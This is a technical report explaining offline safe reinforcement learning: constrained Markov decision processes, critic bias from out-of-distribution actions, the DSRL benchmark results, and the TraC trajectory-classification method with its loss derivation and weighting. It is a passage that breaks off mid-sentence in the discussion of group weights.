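# Offline safe reinforcement learning by trajectory classification and by latent safety constraints

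## Learning a safe policy from recorded data

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded data alone. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability distribution over actions. It should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its accumulated safety violations under a limit that its designers set in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions, observing the results and shifting toward the actions that earned more reward. A car or an industrial robot that learns this way has to make dangerous mistakes before it can learn from them. In the offline setting, the program does not act until training is over, so only the finished policy has to be safe. However, the program cannot test its guesses by acting during training, which causes most of the difficulties described below.

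This report covers two methods that address those difficulties, both starting from the same formal problem. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) introduces TraC, which labels whole recorded episodes as good or bad and trains the policy from those labels. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC, which lets the policy choose only among codes that a trained decoder turns into mostly safe actions.

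### The constrained decision process

Learning a safe policy can be modeled as a constrained Markov decision process. In a driving simulation, for example, the state holds the car's speed, its position in the lane and its sensor readings of nearby vehicles. The action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. This is what "Markov" means. A reward function gives the car a reward for progress along its route. These parts are common to all reinforcement learning problems of this kind. The constrained version adds a cost function, which assigns a non-negative number to every step. In this example, the cost is 1 in each step in which the car hits something, leaves the road or drives too fast, and 0 otherwise.

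One episode, written down in order with its states, actions, rewards and costs, is a trajectory $\tau$. Its return $R(\tau)$ is the sum of its rewards and $C(\tau)$ is the sum of its costs. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of a trajectory that policy $\pi$ produces, and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost. With a cost limit $\kappa$ (some papers write $l$), the task is to find the policy with the highest $J_R(\pi)$ among those that satisfy

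$$J_C(\pi) \le \kappa .$$

A designer could instead multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward, but would then have to guess which weight produces an acceptable number of violations. With a limit, the designer sets that number directly.

Offline, the learner has only a dataset that some behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ produced. Nobody knows this policy, and often it is a mixture of several. The objective therefore gains a second constraint,

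$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon ,$$

where $D$ measures how far the new policy's choice of actions departs from the recorded one. Most papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows large when the new policy favours actions that the behaviour policy almost never took. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the field's problem as a balance of these three competing demands: reward, safety and closeness to the data.

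The safety constraint can conflict with the constraint to stay close to the data. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a dataset that mixes a safe policy with an unsafe one. A learner that stays close to this mixture inherits its unsafe actions. Deleting the unsafe policy's data removes the conflict, but it also removes the transitions with the highest reward. A better policy would combine good stretches from both policies, but a plain closeness constraint does not help find them.

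### Three meanings of "safe"

The constraint above limits the average cost. Other work defines safety more strictly, and a single method can use different definitions in its objective, its training procedure and its claims. Three driving policies with a cost limit of 10 illustrate the differences.

| Policy | Cost per episode | Mean cost | Expected cost within limit | Every trajectory within limit | No violation in any state |
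|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in nine episodes of ten, 80 in the tenth | 8 | yes | no | no |
| B | 9 in every episode | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 0 in every episode | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

Each condition implies those to its left but none to its right. Policy A has a lower expected cost than policy B, even though one in ten of its drives is a disaster. Whether that matters depends on what the cost represents. Bounding the average is sensible for wear on a robot's motors, the cost Xu and colleagues work with, but much harder to defend for collisions.

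The state-wise condition needs more care than the table suggests, because some states are already lost. A car at 30 metres per second in a walled single lane, 20 metres behind a stationary lorry, has violated nothing yet, but no policy can save it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, handle this with reachability analysis, a tool from control theory. Let $h(s)$ be positive when state $s$ violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. Then

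$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

is the worst violation that still lies ahead under the best possible policy. A state is feasible if this value is at most zero, and the policy must then avoid every violation. In an infeasible state it can only keep the damage small.

Zheng and colleagues object to setting $\kappa = 0$, which looks like a simpler way to reach the same goal, because accumulated cost can never be negative. A safe policy must then have a cost of exactly zero, and a learned estimate with any error will almost never equal zero. $V_h^*$ can be positive or negative, which leaves room for error on either side of the boundary.

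In TraC, Gong and colleagues write their objective in terms of expected cost, but their procedure compares each recorded trajectory with the cost limit separately. A trajectory under the limit shows only that one run was safe. Some of the standard test tasks place obstacles at random, so a lucky start can leave a clear path to the goal, where even careless actions earn a high return and incur no cost.

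### Why unfamiliar actions mislead a critic

Most methods rely on a critic, a learned estimate of the future reward or future cost that follows an action. The usual training rule for a cost critic is

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_c(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The state, action, cost and next state all come from the recording. The next action $a'$ does not: it comes from the policy in training, and the dataset may contain nothing like it. Such an action is out-of-distribution, and the critic's value for it is whatever the network happens to output.

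Suppose the recorded drivers, on coming up behind a slow lorry, either braked (true future cost 2) or kept their speed (true future cost 12). None swerved onto the verge (true future cost 30). After training, the critic estimates 2.3 for braking, 11.6 for keeping speed and 0.5 for swerving, which the data doesn't include. A policy that minimizes estimated cost will therefore swerve. The update rule also carries the 0.5 back through the estimates for earlier states, so one error makes the whole approach to the lorry look safe. An offline learner can't correct the estimate by swerving once and observing the cost, as an online learner would.

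The error is systematic as well as large, because maximizing estimated reward favors actions whose reward the critic overestimates, and minimizing estimated cost favors actions whose cost it underestimates. Zheng and colleagues expect severe underestimation when the minimum in their feasibility value is taken over all actions. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem with their estimate of future hazard in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*.

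Both groups respond by using only recorded actions when they train the hazard critic. They fit a state value $V_h$ to the values $Q_h$ of the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error,

$$L(u) = |\omega - \mathbb{1}(u>0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

With $\omega = 0.9$, a recorded action whose hazard is below $V_h$ gets nine times the weight of one whose hazard is the same distance above it. $V_h$ therefore settles near the low end of the hazards in the data, which approximates the minimum over actions. This technique is called expectile regression, and the later methods use versions of it. It cannot supply an action missing from the data, so if every recorded driver hit the lorry, even the lowest hazard would correspond to a collision.

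### Lagrangian training

The standard way to impose a cost limit is to turn it into a price that adjusts itself. A Lagrangian method solves

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi \; V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - \kappa),$$

where $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the policy's expected reward and cost and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. While the estimated cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and violations become more expensive. Once the estimate drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can pursue reward again. Online this works well, since fresh episodes show the actual cost.

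In offline training, the multiplier is adjusted using only the critic's estimate of the cost. If the limit is 10 and the critic's estimate is 6 too low, training settles where the estimate equals 10 and the true cost is 16. If the estimate is 4 too high, the policy settles at a true cost of 6 and gives up reward unnecessarily. Errors in the reward critic can matter less, since adding 100 to its value for every action doesn't change which action is best. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *COptiDICE*: reward estimates need to rank the actions correctly, whereas the learner compares the cost estimate itself with a fixed number. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) make the same argument in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* and add that a new cost limit means training again from the start.

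The critic's bias changes with the policy, so training can oscillate instead of settling on a stable, if wrong, answer. A rising $\lambda$ pushes the policy toward actions with low estimated cost, including out-of-distribution actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The estimated cost then falls, $\lambda$ falls after it, the policy shifts back toward reward, and the cycle can repeat. Lee and colleagues describe this as three intertwined optimizations (policy, critic and multiplier), with errors in each spreading to the others.

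Xu and colleagues observed a similar problem on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost. Half of the data came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. One Lagrangian baseline produced zig-zag learning curves. Another had two multipliers, one for cost and one for distance from the data, which rose alternately until the reward had little weight. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the larger comparison described below also found Lagrangian baselines far over the cost limit.

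### The methods used for comparison

BC-Safe is the simplest of a handful of baselines that appear in nearly every experiment. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to imitate recorded actions, and BC-Safe does this using only the trajectories whose total cost is within the limit. It has no critic, so it avoids a critic's errors, but it also cannot favour safe trajectories with high reward over those with low reward. A different limit requires a different selection of data.

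BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to BCQ, an offline method that learns a generative model of the recorded actions and permits only small changes to what the model produces. The model keeps the policy near the data, while the multiplier is supposed to keep it under the limit.

CPQ, the method of Xu and colleagues, treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe by raising their estimated cost above the limit. It then trains the reward critic so that any next action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit contributes zero to the target value. The policy maximizes the remaining reward value, without a multiplier on cost.

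COptiDICE, from Lee and colleagues, replaces the usual policy and critic with an estimate of how much more or less often each state-action pair would occur under the best policy than in the dataset. This reduces the basic problem to a single convex minimization. Because the estimate also has error, the method constrains an upper bound on the cost.

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) treats control as sequence prediction. It learns to predict the recorded action from recent history and the remaining return and cost. At deployment, the user sets a target return and a cost budget, and after each step the system subtracts the reward and cost just received from them. *CORMA* (2026) describes this procedure for its own extension of the idea. The user can therefore change the cost limit without retraining.

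FISOR, from Zheng and colleagues, aims to satisfy the safety constraint in every state. It first estimates which states are feasible, then trains a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an action over several steps) by weighted cloning. In feasible states, the weights favour safe actions with high reward. In other states, they favour actions that lead to low future violation.

### The DSRL benchmark

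Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built the test bed on which these methods meet. DSRL holds 38 tasks with one dataset each, more than 75,000 trajectories in all, and work from late 2026 such as that of Hu and colleagues still reports results on it. The tasks come from three simulator suites:

- SafetyGymnasium supplies 21 tasks. In 16 of them a point robot or a small car must reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles; in the other five a simulated animal or walker runs under a speed constraint.
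- BulletSafetyGym supplies eight, in which a ball, car, drone or ant runs or circles. Its episodes are shorter, at most 500 steps against 1,000 for most SafetyGymnasium tasks.
- MetaDrive supplies nine driving tasks, which combine three levels of difficulty with three densities of traffic. Cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a range of online safe reinforcement learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, and pooled the trajectories. For driving, they used a rule-based driver model and varied its aggressiveness. They then filtered out trajectories that clustered at similar return and cost. The resulting dataset covers cautious and reckless behaviour far more evenly than most real logs would, and it includes trajectories from well-tuned safe policies. This favours methods that learn by picking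 out good trajectories.

A dataset is harder to learn a safe policy from when its unsafe trajectories earn higher returns than its safe ones. In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues measure this by taking the best return among trajectories within the cost limit and subtracting the best return among those at or beyond it. When the difference is large and positive, ordinary offline reinforcement learning can produce a safe policy by maximizing reward alone, but when it is negative, maximizing reward leads to policies that exceed the limit. The measure breaks down in highly random tasks because some trajectories do well by luck. DSRL also provides filters that deliberately make its data worse. Removing the higher-return half of the low-cost trajectories increased the cost of the learned policies on the BulletSafetyGym tasks. Another filter relabels a few high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward,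 and CPQ's performance in particular deteriorated sharply under it.

DSRL reports two numbers per task:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon}.$$

$r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, so a policy can score below 0 or above 1. The $\epsilon$ in the cost formula is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (The paper prints a factor of 100 in the reward formula, but its tables use a 0-to-1 scale.) A policy counts as safe if its normalized cost is at most 1. The cost limits are 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. Each method is trained at every limit with three random seeds, and the published figure is the mean over limits, seeds and 20 evaluation episodes. The evaluation therefore measures expected cost,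 whatever kind of safety a method was designed for.

Averaged over all the tasks of a suite, the benchmark's own runs gave these results, with normalized reward first and normalized cost second:

| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
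| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |

The results show both failures of a biased cost critic. BCQ-Lag's cost is two to three times the limit. CPQ reaches 12.51 times the limit on one of the button-pressing tasks, while on the driving tasks it almost never violates the constraint but earns less than the worst recorded return. BC-Safe, which imitates the safe trajectories, is the only method in the table whose average cost stays under the limit in all three suites, so it is a more serious competitor than its simplicity suggests. It is still not reliably safe, because in the paper's full results its mean cost exceeds the limit on six of the 29 tasks outside MetaDrive, including 3.38 times the limit on one of the circle tasks. The paper's text incorrectly describes it as under the limit on every task.

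Averages over a suite hide such cases, and averaging over limits hides more. A SafetyGymnasium policy that ignores the limit it was given and always incurs a cost of 30 has normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at limits of 20, 40 and 80. The mean is 0.875, so the table lists the policy as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50 percent. With limits in the ratio 1:2:4, a policy of constant cost is listed as safe until it exceeds the strictest limit by about 71 percent. A designer who needs the strictest limit to hold therefore needs the result at that limit reported separately.

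## How TraC trains a policy as a trajectory classifier

BC-Safe discards every trajectory that exceeds the cost limit. TraC uses these trajectories as examples of what the policy should avoid. Gong and colleagues sort the recorded trajectories into a desirable and an undesirable group, then train the policy so that its own action probabilities tell the groups apart. Training involves no critic and no Lagrange multiplier, only the policy and a frozen copy of an earlier version of it. The procedure has five steps:

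1. Split the trajectories at the cost limit into safe and unsafe ones.
2. Rank the safe trajectories by return. Label the top $x$ percent desirable. Label the bottom $y$ percent undesirable, together with every unsafe trajectory.
3. Give each labelled trajectory a weight.
4. Train a policy on the whole dataset by behaviour cloning, and keep a frozen copy as the reference policy.
5. Continue training the policy with a classification loss. The loss falls when desirable trajectories become more likely than they were under the reference policy and undesirable ones become less likely.

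### Sorting and weighting the trajectories

Suppose a dataset holds eight trajectories and the cost limit is 40. With $x = 50$ and $y = 0$, the labels and weights are as follows.

| Return | Cost | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 60 | undesirable | 1 |
| 800 | 45 | undesirable | 1 |
| 700 | 38 | desirable | 0.925 |
| 600 | 30 | desirable | 0.8875 |
| 500 | 20 | desirable | 0.85 |
| 300 | 10 | none | – |
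| 200 | 5 | none | – |
| 100 | 0 | none | – |

Six of the trajectories are safe, and the top half of these are desirable. The classification excludes the other three, but they still help train the reference policy.

The weight of a desirable trajectory is

$$w_\tau = \delta + (1-\delta)\,\frac{R(\tau) - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns in the whole dataset (here 100 and 900) and $\delta$ is the smallest weight allowed. With $\delta = 0.7$, the trajectory with a return of 700 lies three quarters of the way up the range, so its weight is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.925$. Every unsafe trajectory has weight 1, because Gong and colleagues want the policy to avoid unsafe outcomes whatever they earn.

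These weights favour high returns only mildly. The best desirable trajectory in the example counts 9 percent more than the worst, so the preference for high returns comes mostly from the choice of $x$. With $\delta = 0$ the three weights would be 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5, a much wider spread. Gong and colleagues give $\delta$ as 0.5 in describing the method but list 0.7 in their experimental settings.

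Setting $y = 50$ would move the three cautious trajectories into the undesirable group. Lower returns would instead mean higher weights, so their weights would be 0.925, 0.9625 and 1. The trajectory that earned 100 with no violations would then have the same label and weight as the one that exceeded the limit by half. This discourages overly cautious policies, but it also teaches the policy to avoid some safe actions.

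Changing the cost limit changes the labels. At a limit of 20, the trajectories with returns of 700 and 600 become unsafe and move from the desirable group to the undesirable one. The top half of the safe trajectories is now those with returns of 500 and 300. The reference policy doesn't depend on the limit, so it can be reused, but the classification stage has to run again.

### Why cloning with a minus sign fails

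Behaviour cloning raises the log-probability of recorded actions. An obvious way to use the undesirable group is to subtract its log-probability:

$$\max_\theta\; \lambda_d\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D_d}\Big[w_\tau \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big] - \lambda_u\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D_u}\Big[w_\tau \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's trainable parameters, $D_d$ and $D_u$ are the desirable and undesirable groups, and $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_u$ set their relative importance. Gong and colleagues reject this objective because the logarithm has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of an undesirable action from 1 percent to 0.01 percent improves the objective by 4.6, and so does each further hundredfold cut. Training can therefore improve the objective forever by making a few undesirable actions less and less likely, while the policy gets worse at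 everything else.

The problem is easy to see with a single steering value. Suppose the policy outputs a value $m$ in some state, and its log-probability for a recorded value $a$ is $-(m-a)^2$. In this state the desirable data contain the value 0.2 and the undesirable data contain 0.6. If their total weights are $A$ and $B$, the objective is

$$-A\,(m-0.2)^2 + B\,(m-0.6)^2 .$$

When $B$ is at least as large as $A$, this expression has no maximum, and the output drifts indefinitely. This happens in any state that only undesirable trajectories visit, because $A$ is zero there. When $A = 1$ and $B = 0.5$, the maximum is at $m = -0.2$, so the policy overshoots the action it should imitate by 0.4.

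### From human preferences to a trajectory score

TraC replaces the log-probability with a score that compares the policy with its reference. This score comes from research on how people judge behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) questions the usual assumption that people comparing two short segments of behaviour prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. In one of its examples, the first segment ends with a car speeding toward a brick wall it has not yet hit. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first segment has the higher sum, because the scrape loses some reward and the coming crash lies outside the segment. Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer the segment in which the car escapes.

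They propose that people respond to regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of optimal decisions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return that follows if the car takes action $a$ and then acts optimally, and let $V^*(s)$ be the return if it acts optimally from the start. The optimal advantage is their difference,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Regret is the negated sum of these advantages over the segment, and the probability that a person prefers $\tau^+$ to $\tau^-$ is

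$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau^+} A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau^-} A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If both segments have the same total advantage, the probability is one half. Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a simulated grid world and found that regret predicted these preferences better than the sum of rewards did.

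Using this model directly would require a critic for $A^*$, which is exactly what an offline learner struggles to obtain. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the critic by reading the advantage off the policy itself. They work in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the policy earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Gong and colleagues use a closely related version, in which the policy pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each state, the optimal policy then solves

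$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q^*(s,a)] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets the price of departing. $Q^*$ and $V^*$ now include these penalties. The solution takes the reference policy's probabilities and scales up the better actions exponentially:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\alpha}\right).$$

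$V^*(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} .$$

If $\alpha = 0.2$ and the optimal policy takes an action with probability 0.4 while the reference policy takes it with probability 0.1, the advantage of that action is $0.2 \times \log 4 \approx 0.28$. A network that outputs action probabilities therefore also gives an estimate of the advantage, so there is no need to train a second network.

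Hejna and colleagues substitute their version of this identity into the preference model and train the policy to predict which of two segments a person preferred. They prove that this recovers the optimal policy if the preferences follow the regret model and are unlimited in number. With a finite dataset, many policies can minimize the loss, and some give high probability to actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected segment less weight in each comparison. They also train the policy to imitate the data before training it on preferences. With direct access to the simulator's state and one comparison for every two segments, the method outperformed earlier ones on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks.

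Gong and colleagues use the same sum of advantages to score a single trajectory:

$$\psi(\tau,\pi_\theta) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} .$$

TraC replaces the unknown optimal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and treats $\sigma(\psi)$ as the probability that the trajectory is desirable. The score $\psi$ is positive if the recorded actions are, on balance, more likely under $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference policy, and negative if they are less likely.

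Classifying single trajectories requires a zero point, which comparing pairs does not, since a comparison depends only on the difference between two scores. In the original regret model, advantages are never positive, so even a flawless trajectory would get a probability of at most one half. The reference policy solves this because its penalty allows a positive advantage wherever the optimal policy takes an action more often than the reference does. A score of zero then means that the policy and the reference give the trajectory equal weight.

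Gong and colleagues also argue that a higher score makes a trajectory more likely under the policy. This is true only in comparison with the reference. Without the discount,

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\psi(\tau,\pi_\theta)}{\alpha} + \log p_{\text{ref}}(\tau),$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ are the probabilities of the whole trajectory under the two policies. If training raises one trajectory's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4, the rare trajectory has the higher score but the common one is still 40 times as likely. By the same arithmetic, an unsafe trajectory that was very common in the data can receive a clearly negative score and still occur often.

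### The score as a comparison of squared errors

The policies in TraC's experiments are Gaussian distributions with a fixed variance, so the network outputs only the mean action. The log-probability of a recorded action is then a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from that mean. The constant cancels when the score compares two policies, and $\alpha$ absorbs the multiple. Gong and colleagues therefore compute $\log\pi(a|s)$ simply as $-\|\pi(s)-a\|^2$, where $\pi(s)$ is the network's output. The score becomes

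$$\psi(\tau,\pi_\theta) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \Big( \|\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t)-a_t\|^2 - \|\pi_\theta(s_t)-a_t\|^2 \Big).$$

It measures how much closer the new policy is to the recorded actions than the reference policy is. Suppose the reference steers at 0.3 in some state and the new policy steers at 0.2. A desirable trajectory that steered at 0.1 gains $0.2^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.03$ from this step, before multiplying by $\alpha$ and $\gamma^t$. An undesirable trajectory that steered at 0.6 changes by $0.3^2 - 0.4^2 = -0.07$, so the shift improves the classification of both trajectories.

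Training starts from the cloned policy, which is also the reference, so the two squared errors are identical. Every score therefore starts at zero, apart from any noise from dropout (randomly switching off network units during training), and the classifier initially gives every trajectory a probability of one half.

The formula also limits how high a trajectory can score. At best, the new policy reproduces every recorded action exactly and has zero squared error, so the score cannot exceed $\alpha$ times the discounted squared error of the reference. If the reference has a squared error of 0.04 at every step of a 500-step episode, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible score is about 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. The score has no matching lower limit, because the policy can move as far from an undesirable action as its output range allows. Training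 can therefore push the probability for undesirable trajectories much closer to 0 than it can push the probability for desirable ones to 1.

The discount affects which actions matter. Gong and colleagues include it to reduce variance, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the first 100 steps of a 500-step episode carry about 64 percent of the total weight. If a robot drives well for 400 steps and then runs into obstacles until the end, the undesirable label mostly counts against its good early driving. For some tasks the method also trains on segments sampled from the trajectories, which Gong and colleagues found could work better than using very long episodes whole. The main settings differ among the three suites of the DSRL benchmark:

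| Setting | BulletSafetyGym | SafetyGymnasium | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ (percent) | 50 and 0 | 50 and 50 | 25 and 0 |
| Segment length as a share of the trajectory | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Temperature $\alpha$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Balance of the groups $\eta$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cloning steps | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

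TraC uses no discount on MetaDrive, so every step of a segment counts equally. Each segment covers only a quarter of a drive but takes its label from the whole drive. A segment of careful driving is therefore labeled undesirable if the car crashed after the segment ended.

### The classification loss

With the label $y_\tau$ equal to 1 for a desirable trajectory and 0 for an undesirable one, the loss is the weighted cross-entropy that ordinary binary classifiers use:

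$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\Big[\lambda_d\, w_\tau\, y_\tau \log\sigma(\psi) + \lambda_u\, w_\tau\,(1-y_\tau)\log\big(1-\sigma(\psi)\big)\Big].$$

Neither part of the loss can fall below zero, which limits how much training can reduce the loss by making undesirable actions less likely. Before weighting, an undesirable trajectory contributes 0.693 to the loss at a score of 0 and 0.007 at a score of −5. Lowering the trajectory's probability from there to zero would remove only the remaining 0.007.

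Each gradient update moves the policy toward the actions of a desirable trajectory with strength $\lambda_d w_\tau (1-\sigma(\psi))$ and away from those of an undesirable one with strength $\lambda_u w_\tau\, \sigma(\psi)$. At the start, both $\sigma(\psi)$ and $1-\sigma(\psi)$ are one half, so with the same group weights and no discount, the first update has the same direction as cloning with a minus sign on undesirable trajectories. The two methods start to differ only as the scores move away from zero, because the sigmoid gradually reduces toward zero the contribution of trajectories that the policy already classifies correctly.

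TraC's score is a sum over single steps, and in the gradient every step in a trajectory has the same label, weight and sigmoid factor. Information about the whole trajectory therefore determines how strongly to imitate or avoid its actions, but can't determine which of them caused the cost. This qualifies Gong and colleagues' argument that behaviour cloning loses sequential information because it fits each state and action separately, whereas their score depends on the entire trajectory.

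### What the loss takes from Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Labels on single examples, rather than on pairs, had already proved useful for training language models. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. The method is named after two psychologists who modelled how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In experiments on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or exceeded the performance of a leading method that trains on pairs of answers.

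For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the method calculates the log-ratio $r = \log[\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ and then minimizes

$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] \ \text{ if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] \ \text{ if undesirable}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the reference model, so an answer counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds that estimate. Gong and colleagues credit this work for their rule on group weights. Their loss, like the one in this work, uses unpaired labels and a log-ratio inside a sigmoid.

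TraC omits $z_0$, which is equivalent to setting it to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues allow this if the reference model has already been trained on the same data that serve as desirable examples, but they say an estimate is necessary if the reference was trained on data that the later stage doesn't use. TraC trains its reference policy by cloning the whole dataset, including safe trajectories that may receive no label afterwards, so by their rule it should estimate $z_0$. The omission may matter less for TraC, because a policy with fixed variance can't raise its scores by becoming more certain of all its actions.

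TraC also takes the logarithm of the sigmoid, which changes how it handles surprising examples. The table shows how strongly a desirable example affects the policy under each loss, with equal weights, $\beta = 1$ and $z_0 = 0$.

| Score of the desirable example | TraC | Kahneman-Tversky Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When an example labeled "desirable" has a score of −4, the policy has moved sharply away from it. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization gives such an example almost no weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a benefit when the label is wrong, though it can also keep a model from learning difficult but important examples. TraC gives the example nearly full weight. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried the logarithmic form in their own method, accuracy dropped by 11.0 points on a set of mathematical problems and by 9.4 points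 on a general reasoning test. That result concerns language models, so it gives only a weak reason to expect the same in robot control. TraC's labels follow exactly from recorded costs and returns, but they can still be wrong as descriptions of individual actions.

### The weights of the two groups

Gong and colleagues determine the group weights from two conditions,

$$\lambda_d + \lambda_u = 1, \qquad \frac{\lambda_d N_d}{\lambda_u N_u} = \eta,$$

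with $N_d$ trajectories in the desirable group and $N_u$ in the undesirable one. Solving the two conditions gives

$$\lambda_d = \frac{\eta N_u}{N_d + \eta N_u}.$$

In the example, $N_d = 3$ and $N_u = 2$, so $\eta = 0.25$ gives $\lambda_d = 0.5/3.5 \approx 0.143$ and $\lambda_u \approx 0.857$. The desirable group then has a total weight of $3 \times 0.143 = 0.43$ and the undesirable group $2 \times 0.857 = 1.71$, four times as much, before applying the individual trajectory weights. This ratio stays the same if a different cost limit changes the group sizes. At a limit of 20, there are two desirable and four undesirable trajectories, and $\lambda_d$ rises to 0.333, which keeps the ratio at four.

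According to these equations, a higher $\eta$ puts more weight on desirable trajectories. However, Gong and colleagues write that a higher $\eta$ reduces their weight, and use this to explain why reward fell as they raised it. The evidence is mixed on which version they used. When they increased $\eta$ from 0.25 to 2, normalized reward fell from 0.21 to 0.14 on a task in which a car pushes an object and from 0.74 to 0.66 on a driving task, while it hardly changed on a third task. This would be expected if the program inverted the ratio. But Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a ratio between 1 and 1.5 for most purposes and suggest one below 1 when avoiding bad outcomes matters more than producing good ones. TraC's values of 0.25 and 0.5 follow that advice only if the printed equation is correct.

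The difference is large. With the ratio inverted, $\eta = 0.25$ would make $\lambda_d = 0.727$ and $\lambda_u = 0.273$ in the example, so the desirable group would have four times the total weight of the undesirable one. Consider two nearly identical trajectories on opposite sides of the limit: a desirable one with cost 39 and weight 0.925, and an undesirable one with cost 41 and weight 1. The policy must give them almost the same score, and their opposing pushes balance when

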